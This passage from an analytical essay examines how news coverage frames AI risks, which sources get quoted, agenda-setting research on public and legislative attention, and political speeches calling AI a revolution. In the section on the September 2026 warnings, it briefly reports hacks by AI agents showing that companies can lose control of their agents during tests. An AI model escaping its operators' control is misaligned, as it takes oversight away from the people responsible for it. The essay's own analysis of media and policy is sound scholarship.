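| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |

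Malicious use, which includes cyberattacks, disinformation and targeted manipulation, ranked first in four of the countries, while inequality and other socioeconomic harms ranked first in the United States and South Africa. Privacy ranked second to last overall. Risks from how people use AI, such as overreliance or unsafe use, ranked last at 9.3%. Much of the harm that chatbots do to children would probably fall into that last category, so it was getting little attention up to October 2024.

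In this second study, 20% of American articles reported failures of AI safety, compared with the 7.2% that reported existential risk in the first. The difference is mostly because the safety category includes both loss of control and chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. Left-leaning American outlets wrote more about weak safeguards, and right-leaning ones wrote more about mass harm or extinction.

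News outlets can also cover the same category of risk but disagree about what the problem is. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9% from left-leaning ones. In many of their articles, the right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of color, or that ChatGPT favored the left. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of color and on Porscha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because facial recognition had flagged her as a carjacker. Politicians from both parties may therefore call for laws against AI bias but want incompatible ones.

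Both rankings weaken the idea that extinction took news coverage away from everyday harms, at least until late 2024, but they don't show what any article displaced. They also count a front-page investigation and a short item near the back as one article each, although Entman's point about prominence applies to whole articles as much as to single words. Readers of a newspaper that runs one extinction story on the front page and five privacy stories inside may well end up thinking mostly about extinction.

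### Who gets quoted

J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford studied Britain's 2018 news coverage of AI. They found that nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry provided 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as academia. The coverage also tended to lead readers to expect that AI could solve nearly any problem, which is close to claiming that it will start a new era.

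Rasmus Nielsen, then the institute's director, started from this study in his review of the research, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He added a Canadian study that found very few critical voices in established media, and a review of 30 studies, most of which found positive evaluations and an economic angle. He concluded that industry leads the coverage and that journalists often accept its claims at face value.

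Most of this research predates ChatGPT, and the findings of later studies are more mixed. In the American sample of 2021–22, 155 of the 208 articles quoted someone who worked for a company, but 134 quoted a researcher or other expert outside business. Only 35 quoted a politician or government official, and eight quoted an activist. Of the articles in which every source had a stake in the product, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake or nobody at all.

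The sources may not have made the articles positive, because an article's subject often determines both its tone and the people quoted. A reporter covering a product launch calls the company, while one covering a wrongful arrest calls the victim's lawyer. Reporters can also provide the criticism themselves. When every source had a stake in the product, 38% of *Times* articles still stressed costs, compared with 7% of *Journal* articles.

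Zai and colleagues found that journalists interpreted AI most often, providing 62.6% of the framed passages in their own words. Business provided 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Among passages not provided by journalists, about 36% came from business and about 31% from scientists. That makes industry's share similar to what it was in Britain in 2018, while scientists have nearly caught up. The comparison is rough because Brennen's team counted sources, while Zai and colleagues counted passages in four countries. Still, it suggests that "industry-led" is now too simple a description, and that reporters are responsible for much of how AI appears in the news.

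Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, studied 836 articles in English and 826 in Spanish, from elite and popular newspapers, up to July 2024. They used software to find groups of words that tend to occur together, then read typical articles to identify the stories in them. One common story, often told by leaders of large technology companies, is that AI threatens to wipe out humanity. English-language papers wrote much more about corporate investment and surveillance, while Spanish-language papers gave more attention to education and jobs.

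Two common complaints about AI news can therefore both apply to the same article. Nielsen reported that people in the technology industry privately resent what they see as relentlessly negative coverage about killer robots, while critics think the press is too friendly to the industry. Both complaints fit an article that warns of catastrophe and whose main source is an executive who builds the technology. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

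Former employees are harder to classify. In the American sample, 56% of the 32 articles that quoted a former technology employee stressed costs, compared with 30% of those that quoted a current company employee. Former employees often criticized present harms. Timnit Gebru, for example, worked on AI ethics at Google until she lost her job in a dispute over the company's use of the technology. But Jacob Coxon, also a former employee, warned about extinction. A study that recorded only "former employee" would miss this difference.

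### Why the studies disagree

Studies can classify the same article differently even when each applies its coding rules correctly. Suppose a newspaper reports that a generative AI assistant from Amazon will "transform" how families shop. It quotes an Amazon manager and mentions near the end that an earlier version recommended foods to people who were allergic to them. Graves-Sandriman would count the article as revolutionary because of the word "transform". Vicsek and colleagues would probably find no hype, since the manager promises a useful product rather than a new age. Zai's coders would most likely assign it to the progress frame. Allaham and colleagues would include it only because of the allergies, and their ranking would not reflect the word "transform".

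Researchers also read different amounts of each article. Nielsen cites early work that found British headlines about generative AI swung between promises that it would solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger. Vicsek and colleagues read whole articles, and they note that most research on the surge of news after ChatGPT covered only headlines or parts of the text. Editors tend to put the most dramatic claim in the headline and leave the qualifications for later paragraphs. Headline studies are therefore a poor guide to what reporters wrote, but they may better reflect what most people took in, since many never read further.

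The choice of outlets matters too. The finding that coverage was sober in 2021–22 comes from three elite newspapers that charge for access. Allaham and colleagues used articles that anyone could read for free, and for the six-country study their software could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had found. The two groups of researchers mostly studied different parts of the press. Tabloids might be more dramatic than either, but this is unclear from the available results because Zai and colleagues reported quality papers and tabloids together.

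Automated and human analysis can also give different results for the same articles. Zai and colleagues used both. Their software grouped words into 100 topics with a positive, neutral or negative tone, and two researchers matched each topic to a frame by looking at its 15 most typical words. Both methods ranked progress first and ethics last among the frames. But the human coders rated passages about progress and the economy as mostly favorable, while the software rated them as mostly unfavorable because it missed the context. For instance, an article praising a program that catches criminals contains many words about crime, which the software could count as negative.

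The software also ranked politicians as the most frequent speakers, with 32.8% of the total, although the human coders had put them at 3.2%. It counted people who were the subject of a sentence, whether or not they had expressed a view of AI, and it missed most of the journalists because they rarely name themselves. Findings that AI coverage has turned negative, or that politicians dominate it, can therefore depend on whether a person or a program did the coding.

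Finally, the studies cover different years. Vicsek and colleagues chose a lull, and Graves-Sandriman's generative AI sample comes from the boom that followed, so some of the gap between "mostly sober" and "63.8% revolutionary" is probably a real change in how the news described AI.

### The warnings of September 2026

The angriest critics of AI coverage in 2026 were writing about a single month, when warnings from Coxon and Evan Hubinger led the news for days. The writer Karl Bode said the press's obsession misdirected attention from a deadlier problem, that American regulators no longer function (*AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, 2026). Ten days later, he complained that the *New York Times* had told listeners that Coxon was a whistleblower whose rebellion would "change everything", though Coxon had offered no evidence (*Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, 2026).

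Bode thinks doomsday stories let companies exaggerate what their software can do, executives distance themselves somewhat from their own bad choices, and media owners get clicks without challenging anyone powerful. Jones also thinks journalists were too credulous. In an *Irish Times* column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) made the milder criticism that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

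Linehan's complaint is the easiest to accept. Someone who hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone wants to know how it might happen, how anyone arrived at the number and who disagrees. Bode goes too far in claiming the press told the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. Coxon's warning, as the news reported it, was about what AI could do by the end of the decade, and software doesn't need awareness to be dangerous. Bode also admitted that recent hacks by AI agents had driven the warning. Those hacks are evidence that companies can lose control of their agents during tests, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, and careful reporters could have explained the difference.

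The press has a reasonable defense. A researcher resigning over the danger of his employer's product is news, and so is a senior colleague publicly agreeing with him. A newspaper that ignored these events would have deserved harsher criticism. No reporter could have checked a forecast about the next ten years before a deadline, and newspapers normally attribute such forecasts to the people who made them.

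Skeptics also published articles within days. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in the *Intercept* on September 14, Lennard (2026) argued that presenting the choice as apocalypse or redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons. The same day, Ball wrote in the *New World* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. That is too harsh as a general rule, since company leaders' recent forecasts of AI capabilities were only slightly too optimistic. Five days later, in the *Irish Times* article *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) wrote that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype and serve the industry's need for investment.

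But these were opinion columns, and none could reach as many people as the CNN interview. A skeptical column on another site doesn't help viewers who watched an interviewer accept a number without asking where it came from. The defense would be stronger if reporters and interviewers had raised the columnists' objections with Coxon and Hubinger.

Nobody yet knows how often they did. The samples described here include only written articles, not television or podcasts, and the latest ends in October 2024, almost two years before the warnings. Bode's examples come from a few famous outlets and may or may not be typical. To find out, researchers could collect every article and broadcast from that September that gave Hubinger's estimate and count how many explained the reasoning behind it, quoted someone who disagreed, or mentioned the hacks.

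## How news attention reaches the public and lawmakers

Claim 2 is that epochal language raises AI on the public and policy agendas. Half a century of research shows that people usually come to think an issue matters more when the news gives it more space. Lawmakers respond too, though more readily in what they say than in the laws they pass or the money they spend. But nearly all of this research measures how much coverage an issue gets, while claim 2 is also about the wording of that coverage. Plain articles about AI might make people think it matters as much as the same number of articles announcing a new era would.

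### The Chapel Hill study

During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also counted the stories about each issue in the newspapers, magazines and television newscasts available there. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), they reported that the voters' concerns closely matched the amount of coverage each issue received, with a correlation of +0.97.

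A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is +1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The invented example below uses five issues.

| Issue | Rank in the news | Rank among the public | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Economy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Crime | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Health care | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
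| Housing | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4. The formula multiplies that sum by 6, divides by n(n² − 1), where n is the number of issues, and subtracts the result from 1. With five issues, the result is 1 − 24/120, or +0.8. The correlation is high, but two unrelated lists of five issues would match at least this well about one time in 15.

The correlation is also a poor guide to any single issue. Suppose the news ranks AI first among five issues. If the public ranks AI last but keeps the other four in the same order, the correlation is 0. It is also 0 if the public ranks AI first but reverses the other four. A high correlation across the whole list is therefore weak evidence that news about AI made people care about AI.

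McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, counts more than 300 later studies and reports that the vast majority of comparisons gave correlations of +0.50 or more. The correlations vary by place and time. The correlation was +0.39 in a 1986 mayoral election in Machida City, Japan, while in Buenos Aires it rose from +0.43 to +0.80 as the 1997 legislative elections approached.

The results also vary from person to person. McCombs explains this by the need for orientation, which is high when a subject seems relevant to someone who also feels unsure about it. The correlation with newspaper coverage was +0.29 among people with a low need and +0.68 among people with a high need. For television, the figures were +0.05 and +0.55. By this account, AI coverage should have strong effects, at least among people who expect AI to change their jobs or their children's schooling and don't understand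 how it works. People who find the subject irrelevant will probably ignore even dramatic headlines. In the late 1990s, American news outlets covered President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky relentlessly, but the public still refused to judge his presidency by it.

None of these correlations shows what caused what. Editors may cover what readers already worry about, or readers and editors may both be reacting to the same events.

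### Changing the news to see what happens

Iyengar, Peters and Kinder dealt with this problem by altering the news themselves. For *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (1982), they paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to watch network newscasts on four consecutive days. The participants thought they were watching recordings of the previous evening's news, and none guessed that the researchers had removed some stories and spliced in others from an archive.

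In the first experiment, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defense, and 15 people saw none. Beforehand, the first group ranked defense sixth among eight national problems. A day after the last newscast, they ranked it second, behind inflation, while the other group's ranking of defense hadn't changed. In the second experiment, 17 minutes of defense stories raised defense from sixth to fourth, and 15 minutes of pollution stories raised pollution from fifth to second. Twenty-one minutes of inflation stories had no effect, probably because viewers had already rated inflation's importance an average of 18.5 out of 20.

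The failure with inflation matters for AI because news can raise concern most about issues that people initially rank low. Most voters initially ranked AI well below the cost of living.

The researchers measured importance by adding up the answers to four questions, one of which asked whether the federal government should do more about the problem even if taxes had to rise. Their result is therefore partly about policy urgency as well as salience. But the stories warned about specific weaknesses in specific weapons and forces, and the comparison group saw no defense stories, so the experiment couldn't show whether a story about a new era in defense would have had more or less effect than a plain one.

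It did show that viewers gave the problems in the news more weight when they judged how well the president was doing, an effect called priming. Priming gives politicians their own reason to respond to coverage. If voters who have watched weeks of AI stories start to judge a president on AI, the president's staff will want an AI policy to point to. In *News That Matters*, Iyengar and Kinder added more experiments and an analysis of opinion surveys, and also concluded that coverage of a problem makes people see it as more important.

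The participants were small groups of people in one city, and almost everyone in 1980 got television news from the same three networks. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) pointed out that scholars had come to believe in strong media effects when mass media were saturating the public with the same messages, and they expected findings to become unsettled again as audiences changed. Someone who gets news from podcasts and group chats today may see ten AI stories a day or none.

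King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, ran an experiment with real news coverage. They spent almost five years persuading 48 mostly small American outlets to cooperate. In each of 35 trials, two to five outlets agreed to publish articles on one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose which week the articles would run. They then compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks.

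The articles raised the number of posts by 19.4% on the first day. Over the week they produced 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of an average day's posts or 10.4% of a week's. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, and for men and women. It had disappeared by the sixth day. The articles also shifted the balance of opinion in the posts by 2.3 percentage points toward the side they favored.

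This is the best evidence that news causes public discussion, because the articles were published at random times. A group of three small outlets, which was about average, could get thousands of people talking about a policy. But the effect faded within days, so one alarming interview is unlikely to keep AI on the public agenda for long unless new stories follow. The articles also changed how much people talked far more than which side they took (a 2.3-point shift), which is a reason not to expect too much from slant.

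The trials covered 11 policy areas, and none was technology. Posting about an issue is also different from ranking it as important, and very different from voting on it.

### Whom lawmakers follow

*Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) examined whether politicians lead or follow the public. It used tweets sent in 2013 and 2014 by members of Congress, news outlets, each party's supporters, citizens who followed politics closely, and a random sample of American Twitter users. Software sorted the tweets into 100 topics, 46 of them political issues. A statistical model then estimated how a change in one group's attention predicted changes in the others' over the following 15 days.

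Congress followed shifts in public attention more than it led them. When Democratic supporters shifted 10 percentage points of their attention to an issue, Democrats in Congress added about 3 points of attention over the next 15 days. When the general public made the same shift, which it rarely does, Democrats in Congress added about 2 points and Republicans about 1.5. Republican supporters responded to shifts in Congress by only about 1 point.

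Barberá and colleagues found that news outlets led politicians more than they followed them, and that outlets tracked the interests of party supporters most closely. Journalists therefore seem to amplify what committed partisans already care about. The researchers warn that their model shows who moved first but can't rule out hidden causes. For example, if supporters notice a scandal on Monday and senators notice it on Wednesday, the supporters will seem to have led the senators, even if both groups were reacting to the scandal itself.

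For AI, this implies that a broad rise in public worry may move Congress less than a smaller rise among one party's activists, and that lawmakers might take up AI in whichever form their own supporters prefer. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines how American AI policymaking became polarized after initially looking bipartisan.

Tweeting takes little effort, though, and the evidence that news coverage influences politicians is much weaker for laws. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) compared 19 studies of whether news coverage affects politicians' priorities. Almost half found a strong effect, four a considerable one, three a weak one, and four hardly any. One of the clearest patterns was that studies finding strong effects had looked at symbolic agendas, such as the subjects of a president's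 speeches and press releases, while studies of legislation and spending found much weaker effects.

A president can mention AI on the day of a frightening headline, but a budget needs votes, agreements and an agency to spend the money. Counting speeches after the warnings of September 2026 would therefore overstate what the warnings achieved.

Walgrave and Van Aelst also listed conditions that make politicians more responsive to news, and AI meets only some of them. Politicians respond more to negative news and to new issues, on which they have no settled position. They also respond more when news is the only way to learn about a problem, as it is with loss of control over AI, which people can't observe in their daily lives. But they respond less when responsibility is spread among many agencies, as it is for AI in most governments. They may also respond less to ambiguous reports without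 an obvious solution. A report that AI might kill everyone within ten years, and that experts disagree about what to do, gives politicians little to act on. They can more easily act on a story about a chatbot that coached a teenager toward suicide, because it involves a specific victim, a specific company and a fix.

Describing AI as a revolution might push it up the agenda by making the news more negative and dramatic, but it might also push it down by making the problem seem vague and impossible to solve. Which effect is stronger is an open question.

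One study in the review comes close to testing policy urgency. Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues (1983) found that after watching a television news report, policymakers considered its subject more important and government action on it more urgent. The political scientist John Kingdon, however, interviewed people inside the federal government and concluded that journalists mostly report what officials are already doing. He thought that by the time a story becomes spectacular, officials have often nearly made their decisions.

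Newer research has not settled the matter. The introduction to *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda* counts more than 30 further studies between 2005 and 2015, which cover more countries, use better data and examine the conditions for media influence more closely. Van Aelst (2014), in *Media, political agendas and public policy*, writes that besides applying pressure, the news connects politicians, interest groups and citizens, who can then respond to one another on a limited number of core issues.

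### Why attention comes in bursts

Three theories from political science explain how an issue can get little attention for years and then suddenly occupy a legislature. They make different predictions about a technology that people call revolutionary.

Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams that run through government more or less independently. The problem stream contains conditions that officials have come to think need action, often after a disaster or a new statistic. The policy stream contains proposals that experts and staff members have refined, sometimes for years. The politics stream contains elections, interest groups and the national mood. A law becomes likely when the streams meet, during what Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, and people with a favorite proposal wait for one to open, then present the proposal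 as the answer to whatever problem has just appeared.

Epochal language can change the national mood and make AI look like a problem, but it doesn't supply policy proposals. Kingdon's theory therefore predicts that alarm about AI will mostly help proposals that already exist, including some that have little to do with the alarm. For example, headlines about extinction may give a bill on data centers or deepfakes its best chance of passing. This is one way the second half of claim 3 could come true, because lawmakers in a panic may pass the bill that is ready instead of the one that would help.

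The economist Anthony Downs described a gloomier pattern, the issue-attention cycle, in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). A problem first exists without much public notice. Then people become alarmed about it, but are confident that the country can solve it if it tries. They next discover how much the solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest declines, a new issue takes over, and the old one gets only occasional bursts of attention for a long time. The agencies and programs created during the alarm often survive, so the issue still gets more routine attention than it did at the start.

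On Downs's account, talk of a new era would bring a short period of high urgency, and governments would have to act before the public realized what it would have to give up. A pause on advanced AI is popular until people learn that it might mean giving up cheaper medicine or a rising pension fund. Downs thought the environment would hold the public's attention longer than most issues because pollution threatened almost everyone and people could blame a small group of wealthy companies. Both reasons apply to fears of AI catastrophe. Biased hiring software better fits his usual cycle of rising and fading attention, since it harms a minority while many employers benefit. However, Downs wrote about conditions that stay much the same while interest in them rises and falls. AI improves every few months and keeps producing new incidents, so public alarm could rise again before the cycle finishes.

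In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained both long periods of policy stability and bursts of change. They argued that in most policy areas, a small circle of officials, companies and experts controls policy, shares a favorable picture of the subject and keeps others out. When that picture changes, outsiders get involved and take the issue to courts, states or committees that the circle doesn't control. Each new participant draws in more, so policy can change enormously within a few years before settling into a new arrangement.

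Nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s Americans heard about it mostly as a source of cheap energy and progress, and a government commission both promoted and regulated it. As news coverage turned to accidents and radiation, opponents found sympathetic judges, state officials and members of Congress, and by the end of the 1970s American utilities had almost stopped ordering new reactors. The early enthusiasm and the later alarm left behind different kinds of institutions.

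For AI, this theory predicts that epochal language will have little effect for a long time and then a large one. It also gives word choice more influence than the other two theories do. Officials who see AI as an industrial revolution will give it to ministries that promote industry. If they see it as a danger to the species, security agencies will probably take charge, and if they see it as a source of unfair decisions, civil rights lawyers may take the lead. Whichever group takes charge during the burst may keep control for decades, even after the language that put it there has fallen out of use. Barberá and colleagues also mention that attention has tipping points, near which a small increase can have large political effects. A modest average effect of news on Congress could therefore reflect no effect in most weeks and a large one in a few.

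Researchers could use records of lawmaking to tell the theories apart. The records would support Kingdon's account if the laws that pass after an AI alarm began as bills written before the alarm. They would support Downs's account if attention falls while the problem remains unsolved, and Baumgartner and Jones's if budgets and legal powers jump and then stay at the new level.

### What happened when the subject was AI

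*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) is the most direct test of whether public attention moves American lawmakers on AI. It draws on 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 through 2019, along with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned it. Schiff used keyword lists to identify three frames. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth, the ethics frame concerns issues such as bias and rights, and the competition frame concerns rivalry with China. Schiff also examined whether a week of high activity among the public, Congress or the *Times* was associated with high activity in the other groups.

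When public tweeting about AI rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing, tweets about AI from Congress rose by 22.4%. A one-standard-deviation rise in *Times* coverage of AI went with a smaller increase in Congress's tweets, of 13.1%. A similar rise in Congress's tweets had much less effect on public tweeting, which rose by 2.4%. But all of Congress together sent fewer than seven tweets about AI in an average week, so the 22.4% rise amounts to about one and a half more tweets a week.

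The pattern held only for the innovation frame, where Congress's tweets rose by 20.2%. The estimate for the ethics frame was 13.1%, which could easily be due to chance, and the estimate for the competition frame was close to zero. Schiff concluded that the public influenced how much Congress talked about AI but had no special influence over its attention to ethics.

Yet the ethics frame grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, while among the public it grew only from about 5% or 6% to 8%. Competition with China grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about a quarter, again with no sign that lawmakers were following the public. Lawmakers must have got these two frames from somewhere else, perhaps from staff, advocacy groups, military experts or events.

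People who tweeted with #AI in 2018 were not representative of the general public, so this does not necessarily contradict the finding that the general public hardly leads Congress. Many of them probably worked in technology or invested in it, which would also explain why they tweeted most about innovation. They resemble the attentive citizens in the earlier study.

Weeks with more *Times* articles about AI did not have more public tweets about it (the estimated effect was −0.1%), which bears on the first half of claim 2. News about AI could still affect the public, because the *Times* is one newspaper and its reporters may have been covering things that #AI users had already discussed. But agenda-setting results from elections and defense spending may not carry over to AI.

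Schiff is cautious about causal claims because events outside the model could have influenced everyone at once. The study also counted an article toward a frame if it contained just one keyword, so about 90% of the *Times* articles counted as innovation. A frame that covers nearly every article can't vary much from week to week, so its influence is hard to detect. The data also end almost three years before ChatGPT, when AI was a specialist subject and extinction was rarely part of the debate.

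Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff also ran an experiment on lawmakers, described in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024). In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email each of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States one of six randomly assigned messages. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control message only introduced the think tank. All the messages invited the legislator to a webinar on AI, and the researchers recorded who clicked the links, signed up or attended.

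Legislators who got a story were 30% more likely to engage than those who got the control message, and expert information worked equally well. Stories about ethics were as effective as stories about the economy or China, with members of both parties. Legislators from states that had not passed an AI law were more likely to respond, which fits the idea that politicians are most open on new issues. Legislators with more staff also engaged more, although those with few staff presumably needed the help more.

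Facts and dramatic stories both got legislators' attention, which counts against the common fear that politicians respond only to drama. The result also shows that a story about one man's arrest can compete with a story about a contest between superpowers, so advocates who work on specific harms don't need grand language to get a legislator to open an email.

But a click is a very early step in lawmaking. Schiff and Schiff write that narratives were as "persuasive" as expert information, but their experiment measured interest, which can exist without persuasion. A legislator may attend a webinar on facial recognition and leave opposed to restricting it. The experiment compared stories with facts and one subject with another, all in language plain enough to come from a nonpartisan think tank, and none of the messages described AI as epochal.

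### From attention to a particular policy

The Chapel Hill study, the altered newscasts and most of the work on Congress examine attention. Evidence that AI as a whole gains attention doesn't show that a particular frame changes which policy people choose. Much less research examines policy choice, and very little of it is about AI.

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications about public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys, which can show that worried people want more regulation but not whether a news story made them worried. Only about 31 (12.4%) used survey experiments, and about eight (3.2%) analyzed news coverage. Not all of the experiments were about framing, and fewer still would have included questions about laws. The researchers searched for words like "perception" and "trust", so they may have missed some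 political science studies that use other terms, but that can't explain such a large shortage.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) mapped which survey answers statistically depend on others. People who said they were interested in AI and searched for information about it knew more about the European Union's rules, but this did not translate directly into support for regulation. Support depended more on whether people thought existing rules were adequate. If this is right, news can make people aware of an AI law without making them want a stricter one, and reporting that shows current rules are failing might build more support for regulation than reporting that AI has begun a new era.

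In the same study, the views of people who saw AI mainly as a risk were more closely tied to ideology and emotion. Among those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, support for regulation came through their assessment of the policy itself. Frightening coverage might therefore strengthen opinions that people already hold for political reasons. But the survey was done at a single point in time, and people choose what they read, so those who searched for information may have differed from the rest in unmeasured ways.

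*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a nationally representative 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to test whether trust and perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. To isolate trust and risk, the researchers held constant how often people saw news or stories about AI, so their analysis removes the influence that claim 2 is about.

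In an experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers showed people two proposed regulations side by side and asked which they preferred and how strongly they supported each. The proposals varied in purpose (protecting people from harm or strengthening innovation), in who would write them (governments or technology firms), and in scope (national or international). Varying these features together let the researchers estimate how much each one mattered to people. They repeated the experiment for several uses of AI.

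Such an experiment can show whether people prefer a law that promises safety to one that promises innovation. It tests descriptions of the law, not descriptions of AI. People who have just read that AI will transform civilization might give safety more weight, or might decide that innovation is urgent. Before choosing, participants also answered questions about whether AI would affect them personally and whether the effect would be good or bad. Those questions may have made some people think of dangers they would not otherwise have considered.

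Researchers can also study legislators' positions. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* features political scientist Adam Zelizer, who worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and personally briefed about 75 members on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills, chose four at random for each legislator, and looked at whether the information changed the legislator's position. This goes a step beyond the AI emails because a position on a bill can decide whether it becomes law.

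A similar experiment could test claim 2 properly. Researchers would pick several pending AI bills, such as ones on deepfakes, hiring software and the testing of advanced models. They would give every legislator the same facts about all the bills, but open some briefings, chosen at random, with a passage describing AI as the start of a new era. Higher support for every bill would mean that this language increases policy urgency in general, while higher support for only the bill on advanced models would mean that it changes which risks legislators choose to act on.

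## Political speeches that call AI a revolution, and what they ask for

Political leaders who call AI a revolution disagree about what governments should do. Some want to build data centers and power plants faster, some want to remove regulations, and some want to restrain the most advanced systems. All of them call their requests urgent. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills by mid-September 2026, some to regulate the AI industry and some to help it grow.

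### Building faster

Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that the world faced "a new industrial revolution", comparable to the steam engine or to Bessemer steel, the first cheap mass-produced steel (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025, transcript). He said that AI needed reliable electricity and good chips, and that too many friendly countries were losing their factories and driving power plants off their grids. Countries would win the future by building power plants and chip factories, he said, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

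The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance" all at once in its opening pages. Its measures include faster permits for data centers and chip factories, federal land to build them on, a larger electricity grid, and training for electricians.

European leaders have asked for something similar. At the Paris summit, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that "the AI race is far from over" and announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centers for training models. In November 2026, after EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported her saying that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion. She also said, according to Xinhua, that Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological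 independence. Later that month, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI warned that Europe would fall further behind without immediate action, EUbusiness reported.

Some places do have a shortage of electricity. In April 2026 OpenAI suspended a large computing project in northeast England, where industrial electricity cost about four times as much as in the United States and a grid connection took three to eight years. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the state of AI, describes the case. A British minister could use those two figures to argue for new power lines without mentioning a new era.

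The case for gigafactories is weaker. Zhou reports that only 13% of EU companies use AI, far fewer than in the United States or China. More computing power might help, but many companies may not have reorganized their work to use AI, and a gigafactory wouldn't fix that. Independence is a separate reason for Europe to build, although a center full of Nvidia chips would still leave it dependent on an American supplier.

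### Removing rules

Building faster requires a government to spend money, open land and issue permits, while removing rules requires it to intervene less. Vance also used the idea of a revolution to ask for fewer rules. In Paris, he said the new industrial revolution "will never come to pass" if overregulation stopped innovators from taking risks. He criticized the EU's laws on online content and data protection, and said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that more than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on responsible AI, but the United States did not.

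Epochal framing usually treats change as inevitable, but in Vance's speech the AI revolution could fail to happen, and regulators are the people most likely to prevent it. The urgency comes from the risk of losing the revolution, rather than from the claim that AI is coming whatever anyone does. A legislator persuaded by Vance would expect regulation to hold AI back.

His comparison with steam doesn't support his conclusions very well. He told the summit that AI "will never replace human beings" at work, but steam-powered looms put many handloom weavers out of work. Exploding boilers also killed so many passengers on American steamboats that Congress passed a safety law in 1838 and a much stronger one, with federal inspectors, in 1852, and steam power kept spreading afterward.

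The Action Plan also called AI a revolution, and its requests were more specific. It told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices fraud and deceptive business practices, to review investigations opened under President Biden and make sure that none placed an undue burden on AI innovation. It recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guidelines on AI risk, and steering federal AI funds away from states with burdensome AI laws. Officials thus gave some present harms a lower priority in the name of prosperity and victory, whereas critics of catastrophe talk usually blame the neglect of such harms on warnings of extinction. But the plan also asked for research on controlling AI systems, tests of whether advanced models threaten national security, and better ways to detect fake evidence in court, so it was not simply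 hostile to safety.

In his September 2026 speech to the United Nations, President Trump defended his new name for AI, "super intelligence", as "much more accurate". He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology and compared people who warn about AI with people who warn about climate change, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* (2026). He promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*.

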